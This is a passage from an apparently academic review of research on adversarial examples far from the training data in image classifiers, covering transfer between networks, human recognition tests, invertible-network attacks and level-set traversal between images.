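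Nie and colleagues and Borji both attacked ResNet-152, so their results can be roughly compared. Nie and colleagues' attacks left 80% to 89% of the model's labels unchanged. Borji's left all of them unchanged, even with a minimum L2 distance of 100, which for these images means an RMS change of at least 66 brightness levels. Photographs from ten classes may be easier to attack than photographs from 1,000, but the result still supports the view that the search method caused the earlier failures.

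Borji compared the four attack variants at an equal distance of about 8. ResNet-18 accepted nearly all the images, so VGG-11's classifications are more informative. VGG-11 gave the original label to 62% of the images from plain sign steps and 77% of those from sign steps with momentum. For L2 steps, the figures were 78% without momentum and 83% with it. So the variants produce different images even at equal distance.

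### Success on other networks

An ordinary adversarial example made for one network often fools others, a property called transfer. Far adversarial examples from ImageNet almost never transfer. Nie and colleagues tested each of their four attacks on all twelve pairs of different networks. All 48 black-box success rates were below 4%, and 26 were zero.

Dong and colleagues had attacked the same four kinds of network with ordinary examples. Their I-FGSM images fooled other networks 16% to 38% of the time, and adding momentum raised this to between 36% and 70%. The gap between these rates and those for far examples is large, but success is harder for a far example. An ordinary example succeeds if the other network gives any wrong label. A far example made from a photograph of a dog has to get the label "dog" from a network that may respond to the image as it would to static. An ordinary attack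 that aims at a specific wrong label would be a fairer comparison.

Momentum helps ordinary adversarial examples transfer to other models, but it seemed to do the opposite for far examples. When Nie and colleagues tested images made for Inception v4 on Inception v3, momentum lowered the sign attack's success rate from 3.8% to 0.9%. Distance probably explains the drop, since the momentum attacks changed the images more. Borji compared attacks at equal distance on CIFAR-10 and found that momentum improved transfer.

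Transfer is also hard to judge when the change to an image is small. A slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a second network can label it correctly without any contribution from the attack. On ImageNet, Borji found that VGG-16 gave the original label to 81% of the images made for ResNet-152 at the smallest distance tested. This fell to about 13% at a minimum distance of 30, 1% at 60 and none at 100. Much of the decline occurs because larger changes make the original photograph unrecognizable to another network.

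On CIFAR-10, small changes made by attacking ResNet-18 improved VGG-11's accuracy. VGG-11 labelled 93% of the unchanged photographs correctly, and 96.5% after the attack had moved them by a distance of 2.5. Strengthening the evidence for a class in one network evidently strengthened it in the other. At a distance of 16, VGG-11's accuracy fell to 48.5%.

### Does transfer fall as images become more complex?

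Borji compared transfer across the three datasets and found average label-kept rates of about 97% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. (A second ImageNet test at the same minimum distance gave the 13% above.) Borji's explanation is that changes to simple images preserve the structure that defines the class, which other networks also use, whereas changes to complex images work only on the source model. If this is right, transfer would fall as images become more complex, which would fit both the nearly perfect transfer on MNIST and the nearly complete lack of it in Nie and colleagues' results.

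The distances were not matched, but they do not obviously explain the trend. Transfer was worse on ImageNet even though the RMS change per pixel value was smaller, at about 40 brightness levels compared with about 55 on CIFAR-10. The total distance was larger on ImageNet, about 61 compared with about 12, because its images have 49 times as many pixel values.

Three datasets are very few for a trend, and they differ in much besides complexity. The ImageNet networks are larger and have 1,000 possible labels instead of ten. The choice of networks also matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, 50% of the images made for ResNet-18 kept their label on VGG-11, but only 23% of the images made for VGG-11 kept theirs on ResNet-18. That difference is as large as the one between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet averages, and the ImageNet figure covers only one direction.

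The MNIST results may not be comparable with the others. Even at the largest distance, the second network labelled 94% of the altered digits correctly, so most were still readable to it. Readable digits are not far adversarial examples in the full sense, and their transfer is therefore weak evidence about whether networks agree on meaningless images.

Borji also trained a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another by a mechanism called attention. It was small, with 1.8 million parameters, and labelled 83.2% of ordinary test images correctly. The following percentages are for CIFAR-10 images at a minimum distance of 12:

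| Source model | Label kept by ResNet-18 | Label kept by VGG-11 | Label kept by ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| VGG-11 | 23 | 100 | 22 |
| ViT | 13 | 16 | 100 |

With ten equally common classes, a network that gave every image the same label would score 10%. The other two networks score little better than this on images made for the ViT. These images also stop transferring at a much shorter distance. Borji measured retention, a network's accuracy on the changed images divided by its accuracy on the originals. At a distance of 2.5, the other networks' average retention was 98% for images made for ResNet-18 and 95% for those made for VGG-11, but only 53% for those made for the ViT. The comparison includes only one small transformer, so it is hard to tell whether attention is the cause.

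### What predicts transfer?

On images made for one of the convolutional networks, the ViT's retention was 8 to 11 percentage points below that of the other convolutional network at every distance from 2.5 upwards. Borji had expected the ViT to do better, because the attacks destroy fine texture much faster than edges, and vision transformers rely more on shape than convolutional networks do.

How well an image's edges were preserved did not predict whether it would transfer, either. Borji compared the edges in each changed image with those in its original and checked whether images with better-preserved edges more often kept their label on VGG-11. The correlation was never stronger than 0.12.

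Closeness to the training data predicted which images would transfer to other models only when the changes to the images were small. Borji measured closeness inside the source model, as the distance between an image's activations and those typical of the training images, adjusted for how much the activations normally vary. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image that transfers is closer to the data than a randomly chosen one that does not, so chance is 0.5. The AUROC was 0.73 for changes of size 2.5, about 0.5 for size 8, and 0.39 for size 16, where the images that transferred tended to be further from the data.

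The first of these numbers is less reliable than it looks, because VGG-11 mislabelled only 3.5% of images at that distance, leaving few failures to compare. The later numbers are based on many correctly labelled and many mislabelled images. They show that being typical for the source model doesn't make a far image more likely to be labelled correctly by another network. Closeness measured in the second network's own activations might be a better predictor.

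### Why do other networks disagree?

A natural explanation is that training forces networks to agree only near the training data. Two networks trained on the same photographs of dogs both learn to label them "dog". Neither is trained on static, so how each one labels it depends on its architecture and random starting weights.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared networks' decision regions directly. They picked three CIFAR-10 training images at random, took the plane through all three, and recorded each network's label at 2,500 points on it. They repeated this for 500 sets of images. Two ResNet-18 networks trained from different starting weights agreed on about 84% of the points, and two ViTs on 75%. Convolutional networks with different architectures also had very similar regions, but the ViTs' regions differed substantially from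 theirs.

Agreement was higher on real photographs. In a separate test, Somepalli and colleagues found that retrained ResNet-18 networks gave the same label to 96% of test images. Agreement fell to 84% after mild random changes, such as rotation, blurring and altered colours, that left most pictures recognisable. For ViTs, the same changes reduced it from 87% to 78%.

Decision regions were simpler far from the data. When Somepalli and colleagues drew planes through images of random pixels, each network gave almost the whole plane one or two labels, but these differed between networks. Their DenseNet, another convolutional network, labelled all such images "bird", while their ViT labelled them "frog" or "automobile". Somepalli and colleagues also prove that a network whose output changes slowly enough from one image to the next must give nearly the same output over most of the input space,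 although the proof does not determine what that output will be.

This suggests that transfer is poor because each network has its own default label for random static and its own exceptions. Static that ResNet-18 labels "dog" with high confidence is one of ResNet-18's exceptions, found by following its gradients. Another network will usually give the image its own default label, so the image will keep its original label mainly when that label happens to be the other network's default. If this is right, the original class should predict transfer at large distances, while edges and closeness to the data should not. Sorting the transfer results by class would test this.

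The evidence for this account is indirect. Somepalli and colleagues calculated agreement scores only for planes through real images, and for random pixels they show plots of a few examples. They did not study far adversarial examples, which are found by search and may not behave like random pixels. Borji's results fit the account only in part. Images made for ResNet-18 transferred better to VGG-11 than to the ViT, as expected of two convolutional networks, but images made for VGG-11 transferred equally poorly to ResNet-18 and the ViT.

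Ordinary adversarial examples stay close to real photographs but also lose much of their effect on other networks, so distance from the data can't fully explain why far examples do. Dong and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, in which a repeated search exploits peculiarities of the source model. A far attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, so it could overfit in the same way.

Low transfer doesn't show that networks share no adversarial images far from the training data. Nie and colleagues and Borji both followed the gradients of one network at a time, so a second network need not give the resulting images the same label, even if there are other images on which both would agree. Dong and colleagues made ordinary adversarial examples transfer better by averaging the logits of several networks and attacking them together. With the sign of the gradient step reversed, the same method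 could search for static that several networks all label "dog". If it found some, and a network left out of the attack gave the same label, then overfitting to the attacked network would be the better explanation for the low transfer.

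## Can people still recognise the images?

The claim that far adversarial examples expose a failure depends on people doing worse than the model on the same images. Borji (2022) and Nie and colleagues (2025) assumed that they would, but neither tested it.

A minimum pixel distance can't replace such a test. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four ordinary attacks with the same L-infinity limit. Ten people each looked at 40 attacked images and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack but about 30% of those from two others. Researchers' impressions are unreliable too. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of images from attacks that earlier papers had called imperceptible, and found that people could easily tell the images from real photographs.

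### A test with five people

In 2026 Borji ran a small pilot with CIFAR-10 images made by attacking ResNet-18. Participants saw each image enlarged and chose one of the ten classes or "Cannot tell", with no time limit. Unaltered photographs served as attention checks, and nobody saw the same photograph altered at two distances. As a control, some photographs had random Gaussian noise added instead, scaled to the same L2 length as the attack's changes. All five participants passed the attention checks, and together they made 260 judgements.

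| Minimum L2 distance | Judgements of attacked images | Correct (%) | 95% confidence interval | "Cannot tell" (%) | Correct with noise instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 40 | 85 | 72–95 | 7 | – |
| 1 | 16 | 88 | 69–100 | 6 | 73 |
| 2.5 | 17 | 88 | 71–100 | 0 | 81 |
| 5 | 19 | 63 | 42–84 | 11 | 50 |
| 8 | 19 | 37 | 16–58 | 37 | 44 |
| 12 | 23 | 9 | 0–22 | 78 | 8 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 0–25 | 83 | 5 |

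ResNet-18 scored 100% throughout, because Borji used only images that it still labelled correctly. At a distance of 16, people scored 92 percentage points lower. Part of this gap existed before the attack, because people misjudged 15% of the unaltered photographs, which are tiny, while Borji had selected photographs that ResNet-18 got right.

The intervals are wide, but the fall in accuracy is much larger. The pilot had only five participants, so it can't show how much people differ. The last row is based on 12 judgements, of which one was correct, one was wrong and ten were "cannot tell".

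Borji counted "cannot tell" as incorrect, although ResNet-18 had no such option. If people had guessed at random whenever they answered "cannot tell", their expected score at distances of 12 and 16 would have been about 17%. Their guesses might have been better than random, because when they named a class at these distances, they were right three times out of seven. But they would have needed to guess extraordinarily well to match ResNet-18's score.

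The comparison with noise is inconclusive. People did better on attacked images than on noisy ones at a distance of 5, but worse at 8, and the intervals overlap.

### Can another model stand in for people?

Borji also used three other classifiers as substitutes for human judgement. One was VGG-11, the second network from the transfer tests. Another was trained on edge maps, which reduce a picture to its outlines. The third was CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, which classified each picture by choosing the best match among ten class names. On CIFAR-10, the first two labelled these percentages of images correctly:

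| Minimum L2 distance | VGG-11, attacked | VGG-11, noise | Edge classifier, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 93 | 60 |
| 2.5 | 96.5 | 54 | 40 |
| 5 | 80 | 20 | 19 |
| 8 | 64 | 15 | 13 |
| 16 | 48.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |

Noise harmed VGG-11's performance much more than an attack of the same size did. Borji concludes that the loss of so much of the picture does not fully explain why the attacked images are hard to recognise. The difference may arise because the attack has to preserve the model's label, so part of its change goes in directions that do little damage to the picture, while noise goes in every direction.

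The pilot gives reason to doubt this use of VGG-11. With noise at a distance of 8, VGG-11's accuracy fell to 15%, while people scored 44%. On attacked images at a distance of 16, VGG-11 did better than people, scoring 48.5% to their 8%. VGG-11 is evidently more sensitive to noise than people are, a common weakness of such networks, and it may also respond to features that the attack strengthened in ResNet-18. It probably understates the gap between people and ResNet-18, which makes it conservative evidence that the gap exists, but it is poor evidence about whether noise or the attack does more harm to human recognition.

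The edge classifier is too weak to provide much evidence about what people can recognise. It mislabelled 40% of the unaltered photographs, and at a distance of 5 it scored 19%, while people scored 63%.

On ImageNet, a second convolutional network can't separate the two kinds of damage either. At a minimum distance of 30, VGG-16 labelled 12.5% of attacked images and 15.5% of noisy ones correctly, so both scores were close to the floor. CLIP did better, and its results reversed between the datasets:

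| Dataset and minimum distance | CLIP, attacked (%) | CLIP, noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 66 | 17 |
| ImageNet, 100 | 33 | 61 |

Borji takes this to mean that the ImageNet attack destroys more of a picture's meaning than noise does. Part of the reversal may come from the control, because Borji scaled the noise to the right length before clipping pixel values to the valid range, and clipping shortens the noise. If the original brightness values were evenly spread, the ImageNet noise would lose about 15% of its length. Resolution may matter more, because independent noise tends to average out over neighbouring pixels in a large photograph, leaving the object visible, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has few pixels to average. CLIP's accuracy on attacked images fell to 24% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on ImageNet at the largest distances, so these results support a gap on both datasets. The ImageNet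 test had no human participants.

Studies with more participants give mixed results on how well models can stand in for people. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) adjusted noise until a network's activations matched those for a photograph. Other networks' recognition of the resulting images was a good predictor of people's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) found a looser match between models and people. It generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time on average. Seventeen classifiers not used to make the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, where chance is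 50%.

### What the attack leaves of the picture

Borji also measured how much of the texture and edges survived in the CIFAR-10 images. The texture score compares how often particular grey levels occur next to each other in the original and the changed image. It fell from 0.83 at a distance of 1 to 0.30 at 2.5 and zero at 5. The edge score measures the overlap between the two images' edge maps and is 1 when the maps are identical. It fell more slowly, from 0.76 at a distance of 1 to 0.45 at 5 and 0.31 at 16. Images made for the vision transformer (ViT) followed much the same pattern.

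People still recognised 63% of images at a distance of 5, where the texture score was zero, so they evidently didn't need the original texture. Borji's broader conclusion, that the attack destroys texture far faster than shape, is less well supported. The texture and shape scores are on different scales, and unrelated edge maps overlap by chance. If 30% of the pixels in each of two unrelated images counted as edges, their expected shape score would be 0.3, about the same as the score at a distance of 16. Borji doesn't report a baseline for this chance overlap. A different texture measure stayed near 1 at every distance, which Borji attributes to overall colour dominating the measure.

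Borji expected the ViT to be sensitive to shape, which would help it use the surviving edges, but it did poorly in the transfer tests. Borji concludes from this that convolutional networks' reliance on texture does not explain the gap between people and models. The test was weak, because the ViT was small and Borji inferred its sensitivity to shape from studies of other transformers.

Feather and colleagues provide better evidence for the same conclusion. They used networks trained on photographs with altered textures, a method known to make networks rely more on shape. People recognised images matched to these networks' activations no more easily than images matched to the activations of ordinary networks.

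### Can people guess the machine's label?

Research suggests that people can recognise more in fooling images than they realise. Nguyen and colleagues described some of their fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed these images to groups of about 200 people and asked them to guess which label a network had chosen. When given a choice between the network's label and a random alternative, people picked the network's label 74% of the time.

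In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran new experiments. The table gives average agreement with the network in selected tests from both papers.

| Study | Task | Agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone | Two labels, one of them random | 74 | 50 |
| Zhou and Firestone | The network's first and second choices | 62 | 50 |
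| Zhou and Firestone | 48 labels | 10 | 2 |
| Zhou and Firestone | Match a label to one of eight images of static | 29 | 12.5 |
| Dujmović and colleagues | Four labels, three of them random | 50 | 25 |
| Dujmović and colleagues | Four labels, all plausible | 28.5 | 25 |
| Dujmović and colleagues | Match a label to one of three gradient-made images of static | At chance | 33 |

Part of the dispute was over how to report the results. Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of participants who beat chance, which was about 90% with 48 labels. Dujmović and colleagues pointed out that two matches in 48 were enough to count as beating chance, and that 45% of blindfolded participants would have passed by that measure. None of the 335 people given 48 labels agreed with the network on even half of the images. A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), applied a stricter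 standard to the two-label test by requiring each person's confidence interval to exclude chance. This lowered the share who passed from 98% to 81%.

These corrections make the effect smaller but do not remove it. Firestone, who reviewed the reply by Dujmović and colleagues, objected that he and Zhou needed only above-chance agreement to show that the images were not "totally unrecognizable". He also quoted a message in which Nguyen conceded that the phrase "might have been an overstatement". Dujmović and colleagues accept that the images are not totally unrecognisable, but reject the suggestion that people and networks recognise objects in similar ways.

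Their test with plausible labels supports their view. A network choosing among 1,000 labels was over 99% confident that an image of a glowing orange curve was a "volcano". People could easily rule out random alternatives, but had much more trouble when the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve. Colour and outline let people narrow down the options, but rarely to a single class.

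Of these images, the static made by following gradients is the most similar to far adversarial examples. Dujmović and colleagues started with random pixels and followed a network's gradients until its confidence in a chosen class exceeded 99%. People performed at chance, and they did not do significantly better on any single image. Firestone accepted this result but suggested that human eyes may be unable to resolve the patterns that the network uses. Unlike this static, a far adversarial example may contain remnants of an original photograph.

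### Choosing a label or naming an object

A forced choice can reveal a slight resemblance that a person would never mention unprompted. Someone shown a yellow blob may have no idea what it is and still choose "bagel" over "pinwheel". *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* deliberately used this sensitivity by asking people which of two nearly identical versions of a picture looked more like a given class. Their choices could reveal the influence of small changes that the picture's obvious subject would otherwise have hidden.

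Free naming is a harder test, because people have to name what they see without a list of labels. None of the tests in the table used it. Even when Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?", they had participants choose from 48 labels. They thought it unlikely that people could easily have identified the classes without some idea of the options. They also distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing, which a standard classifier can't do. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one.

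People sometimes can't recognise the images even in a forced-choice test. Feather and colleagues gave people 16 categories to choose from, and note that this allows above-chance scores even on severely distorted images. Yet people scored close to chance on images matched to the last-layer activations of ten conventionally trained networks.

Borji's pilot falls between the two methods because it offered a list of classes but let people decline to choose. At distances of 12 and 16, they declined in 28 of 35 judgements. This is good evidence that they did not recognise the images, but they might still have picked the right label more often than chance if forced to choose. Even a forced-choice score of 30% would leave a large gap in accuracy and would not justify the model's near-certainty. Reznik and colleagues had participants mark every choice as "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing". With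 far adversarial examples, the same method could measure how much people can infer from an image and how sure they are.

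## Can an image be turned into any other without changing the model's output?

The attacks of Borji and of Nie and colleagues follow the loss to whatever image results, but other methods let the attacker choose the final image. For example, the attacker might start with a photograph of a goose and end with what looks like a particular photograph of a dog, while the network still classifies the image as a goose with the same confidence.

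If the network labels the dog photograph correctly, an attacker can't turn another image into an exact copy of it without changing the output. The attacker can at most produce a picture that a person can't tell apart from the photograph.

### Keeping the logits and replacing everything else

An ordinary network discards information at many layers, which makes it hard to work out which images share a given set of logits. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this by building a network that discards nothing until the last step. It turns the d pixel values of an image into d other numbers, and the calculation can be run backwards to recover the image exactly. Some of these numbers are the logits, one per class. The others, which they call nuisance variables, do not affect the label. With 1,000 classes, a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 1,000 logits and 149,528 nuisance variables.

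The attack takes the logits from one image and the nuisance variables from another, then runs the network backwards on the combination. Suppose a network takes two pixels, and its logit is their sum and its nuisance variable is the first pixel minus the second. Image A is (6, 4), with a logit of 10 and a nuisance variable of 2. Image B is (2, 10), with a logit of 12 and a nuisance variable of −8. Combining A's logit with B's nuisance variable gives the image (1, 9), which has the same logit as A but looks much more like B.

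The same thing happened with real images from MNIST and ImageNet. The combined image looked like the one that had supplied the nuisance variables, apart from occasional coloured blotches. On ImageNet, the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the other image. The result isn't due to a poor classifier, because the network was about as accurate as standard ones (its ImageNet error rate was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18). However, the evidence consists of pictures that Jacobsen and colleagues did not ask people to label.

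They also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152, which cannot be run backwards. They started with an image of one class and changed it over 3,000 gradient steps to bring its logits close to those of an image of another class. The match was only approximate, but the network failed in the same way.

### Why does training allow this?

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for putting enough information into the logits to predict the label. Once the logits do this on the training data, the loss gives the network no reason to use any other evidence about the class, even if the image contains plenty. In terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, the image's information about the label y splits into two parts:

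I(y; image) = I(y; logits) + I(y; nuisance variables | logits)

The second term is the information the nuisance variables add about the label once the logits are known. It can be zero on the training data even if the nuisance variables alone would predict the label perfectly, because they always agree with the logits there. An attacker makes the two disagree, and the network's prediction depends only on the logits.

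The nuisance variables did contain the missing evidence. A second classifier given only the nuisance variables of MNIST digits had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the original classifier's 0.39%.

Jacobsen and colleagues then changed the loss. During training, the second classifier learned to predict the digit from the nuisance variables, while the network learned to prevent this. The second classifier's error rate rose to 27.7%, and the network was no less accurate than before. Random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time, so the nuisance variables still contained a good deal of information about the digit. But replacing them now changed the style of a digit without turning it into another digit.

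In another test, Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each training digit, in a position that revealed the digit's class. Networks trained with cross-entropy made no errors on these images. When the pixel was missing, the error rate was 74% for a ResNet and 57% for the invertible network. The new loss reduced the invertible network's error rate to 35%. These results support the claim that cross-entropy is part of the cause, at least for digits. It can't be the whole cause, because any network with fewer logits than pixels can give different images the same logits.

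Later work found that the logits of a real photograph contain a lot of information about its appearance beyond its class. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their logits alone. The reconstructions usually had the right kind of object, colours, textures and background, but lost details such as whether an animal faced left or right.

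This is compatible with the results of Jacobsen and colleagues, because the generator learned which real photographs tend to go with which logits, whereas the attack creates combinations of logits and nuisance variables that real photographs don't have. The reconstructions also matched the originals less well in how the network classified them than in how they looked. When the original had been classified correctly, a standard ResNet-152 gave the reconstruction the same label only 49% of the time.

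### Which directions leave the output unchanged?

Invertible networks are unusual, but gradients reveal the same freedom in any network with a smooth output. Let g(x) be the confidence in a class, and suppose an image moves along a path x(t) on which the confidence is always c. The rate of change of g along the path must then be zero. By the chain rule, this rate is the gradient multiplied entry by entry with the direction of travel x′(t) and summed:

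∇g(x) · x′(t) = 0

A path keeps the model's confidence constant only if the dot product of its direction and the gradient is zero at every point, which means the path is perpendicular to the gradient. Ordinary attacks move along the gradient instead.

In a space with d dimensions, d − 1 independent directions are perpendicular to the gradient, and a small step along any of them leaves the model's output unchanged to first order. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 3,071 of 3,072 directions. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) prove that if the gradient is nowhere zero on a level set (the set of inputs that share one output value), the level set is a smooth surface with d − 1 dimensions.

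As in the toy classifier, preserving every output rules out at most one direction per output, so with 1,000 logits and 150,528 pixel values, at least 149,528 directions remain. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) uses these directions in an algorithm for transformers. The algorithm computes how every output changes with every input, finds the directions in which no output changes, takes a short step in one of them at random, and repeats. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of inputs, so large images require a lot of it.

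Even a perfect classifier can have free directions. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 10. A perfect classifier computes a point's distance from the centre and compares it with a threshold of 5.5. Its level sets are spheres, so 99 directions are free at every point, but following them only moves a point around its own sphere. Now suppose the classifier doesn't use the last coordinate. It can still classify test points perfectly, because one coordinate out of 100 rarely matters. It also still has 99 free directions, but one of them is now the last coordinate, and increasing that coordinate to about 10 moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the output.

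The good classifier and the bad one have the same number of free directions. Researchers have to follow the level set to find out whether it connects an image to one from another class.

### Following a level set to a chosen image

Balasubramanian and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Level Set Traversal. It takes a source image, such as a goose, and a target image of another class, such as a dog. Starting with x as the source image, each iteration has five steps:

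1. Subtract the current image from the target: Δ = x_target − x.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for the source class, "goose".
3. Remove the part of Δ that is parallel to the gradient: Δ⊥ = Δ − (g · Δ / ‖g‖²) g.
4. Move the image by η · Δ⊥, and add a small corrective step against the gradient.
5. Check the confidence in "goose". If it has fallen too far below its original value, stop and keep the previous image.

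For ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues set η to 0.01, allowed confidence to fall by up to 0.2, and ran 400 iterations. The corrective step is necessary because a straight move along Δ⊥ drifts slightly off the curved level set. The correction changes no pixel by more than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A two-pixel image is enough to show one iteration. Let the image be (0.2, 0.6), the target (0.8, 0.4) and the gradient (1, 2). To make the effect visible, let η be 0.1 and the limit on the corrective step be 0.01.

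- The difference is Δ = (0.6, −0.2).
- Multiplying it by the gradient gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2, and the gradient's squared length is 1² + 2² = 5. The part to remove is 0.2/5 = 0.04 times the gradient, or (0.04, 0.08).
- This leaves Δ⊥ = (0.56, −0.28). It is perpendicular to the gradient, because 0.56 × 1 − 0.28 × 2 = 0.
- A tenth of Δ⊥ is (0.056, −0.028), and the corrective step is (−0.01, −0.01).
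- The new image is (0.246, 0.562).

The distance to the target has fallen from 0.63 to 0.58. To a first approximation, the loss has fallen by 0.03, entirely because of the corrective step.

The search stops making progress when Δ is parallel to the gradient, because step 3 then removes all of Δ. At that point, no small move along the level set brings the image closer to the target. The remaining gap is the change that would make the network label the dog photograph "goose", so the end point is also an ordinary adversarial example made from the dog. The search will therefore come very close to its target if small changes can easily fool the network.

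### How close does the search get?

Balasubramanian and colleagues paired each of about 1,000 ImageNet source images with five random targets from other classes. They tested a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, DeiT-S, each in a normal and an adversarially trained version. For CIFAR-10, they paired each of 1,000 source images with one target from each of the other nine classes, and tested four WideResNets, three of them adversarially trained. The table shows how much the final images differed from their targets. RMS differences are in brightness levels, and a structural similarity of 1 means the images are identical.

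| Network | RMS difference from target | Structural similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, normal | 2 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, normal | 3 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 12 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, normal | 5 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, adversarially trained (three networks) | 28–32 | 0.70–0.74 |

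For the normally trained networks, the final image was almost indistinguishable from the target. For the adversarially trained networks, the final images stayed further from the target, as one would expect if the remaining gap is the size of an ordinary adversarial change. Images made for the adversarially trained DeiT-S contained visible traces of the source but still looked much more like the target.

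Keeping the label "goose" barely slowed the search until the picture was nearly identical to the dog photograph. With η at 0.01 and no need to keep the label, each step would close 1% of the remaining gap, so every 100 steps would reduce the gap to 37% of its previous size. In a separate test on the normal ResNet-50, the RMS difference was 36 brightness levels after 100 steps, 13 after 200, 5 after 300 and 2 after 400. For the first 300 steps, this is almost exactly the unconstrained rate.

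Without the small corrections, however, the average difference after the search was 24 brightness levels instead of 2. Corrections a tenth of the usual size were enough to bring it back to 2.

### Straight paths and triangles

The search follows a path of many short steps, but Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the network's confidence in the source class usually also stays high along the straight line from the source image to the final one. They also measured this confidence across triangles whose corners were the source image and two final images made from it, using 66 evenly spaced points per triangle on ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the share of points where the confidence was at most 0.2 below its value at the source image.

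| Network | Confidence on source (%) | Average on straight paths (%) | Share of triangle still confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, normal | 99 | 96 | 53 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 88 | 93 | 85 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, normal | 85 | 94 | 71 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 76 | 73 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, normal | 99 | 98.5 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, adversarially trained (three networks) | 63–75 | 77–88 | Over 99 |

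Halfway along one of these lines, the picture is roughly a double exposure of a goose and a dog. A model could defensibly label it "goose", but not with near-certainty. The second half of the line is stronger evidence of a fault, because the dog increasingly dominates the picture.

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to large changes. Tramèr and colleagues had already claimed this for changes within the training limit. The triangles support the conclusion for the ResNets but not clearly for DeiT-S. The comparison also favours the adversarially trained networks, because their final images are further from the targets. Triangles stay more confident when the search stops early. On the normal ResNet-50, stopping after 100 steps raised the confident share from 53% to 89%. This does not explain the whole difference between the two ResNet-50s,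 because after 200 steps the normal network's images were still further from their targets than the adversarially trained network's final images, yet its confident share was only 67%.

### Is the region shaped like a star?

A set is star-shaped if it has a central point that can be joined to every other point in the set by a straight line that stays inside the set. Balasubramanian and colleagues infer a "star-like" structure within the superlevel set of a class, with the source image at the centre and an arm extending towards each target. They suggest that there may be as many arms as there are images in all the other classes. Confidence drops sharply if a line continues even slightly past the final image, so each arm ends right next to its target.

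Their own comparison with ordinary attacks shows that the whole superlevel set is not star-shaped around the source image. They took 1,000 pairs of images and used a standard targeted attack to change one image in each pair slightly, so that the normal ResNet-50 gave it the label of the other, the source image. In the goose example, this produces a dog photograph that the network confidently labels "goose", as Level Set Traversal does. But on the straight lines from the source images to the attacked images, the median confidence in the source's label dropped to nearly zero before rising again. On the lines to the images from Level Set Traversal, it stayed close to 100%.

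Two pictures can therefore look like the same dog and both be classified as geese, while only one has a straight path to the real goose along which the network stays confident. The arms are only part of the superlevel set. Some of the other parts may still be connected to the source by a curved path. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) report in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* that images with similar predictions are generally connected by a path of low loss.

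Balasubramanian and colleagues tested about 5,000 randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet images, which is good evidence about typical pairs of photographs but can't show that an arm reaches every image. Even within the sample, with an average confidence of 96%, up to 8% of the points could have had a confidence below one half.

Confidence could also drop between two sampled points, and on CIFAR-10, Balasubramanian and colleagues checked only ten points per line. For many networks, an exact check is possible. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that splits a line into segments on which a piecewise-linear network, such as a ResNet, is exactly linear. The loss is convex along each segment, so confidence is lowest at one of the two ends. Checking the ends of every segment would therefore show whether confidence stays high along the whole line, but not whether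 it stays high along neighbouring lines. The method doesn't apply directly to transformers, which are not piecewise linear.

The triangles show that the model is often not confident in the region between two arms. For the normal ResNet-50, confidence is below the threshold in nearly half of the average triangle. Triangles are also two-dimensional slices of a space with 150,528 dimensions, so we can infer little from the share of their area above the threshold about how much of the space the high-confidence region fills.

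### Matching the embeddings of vision transformers

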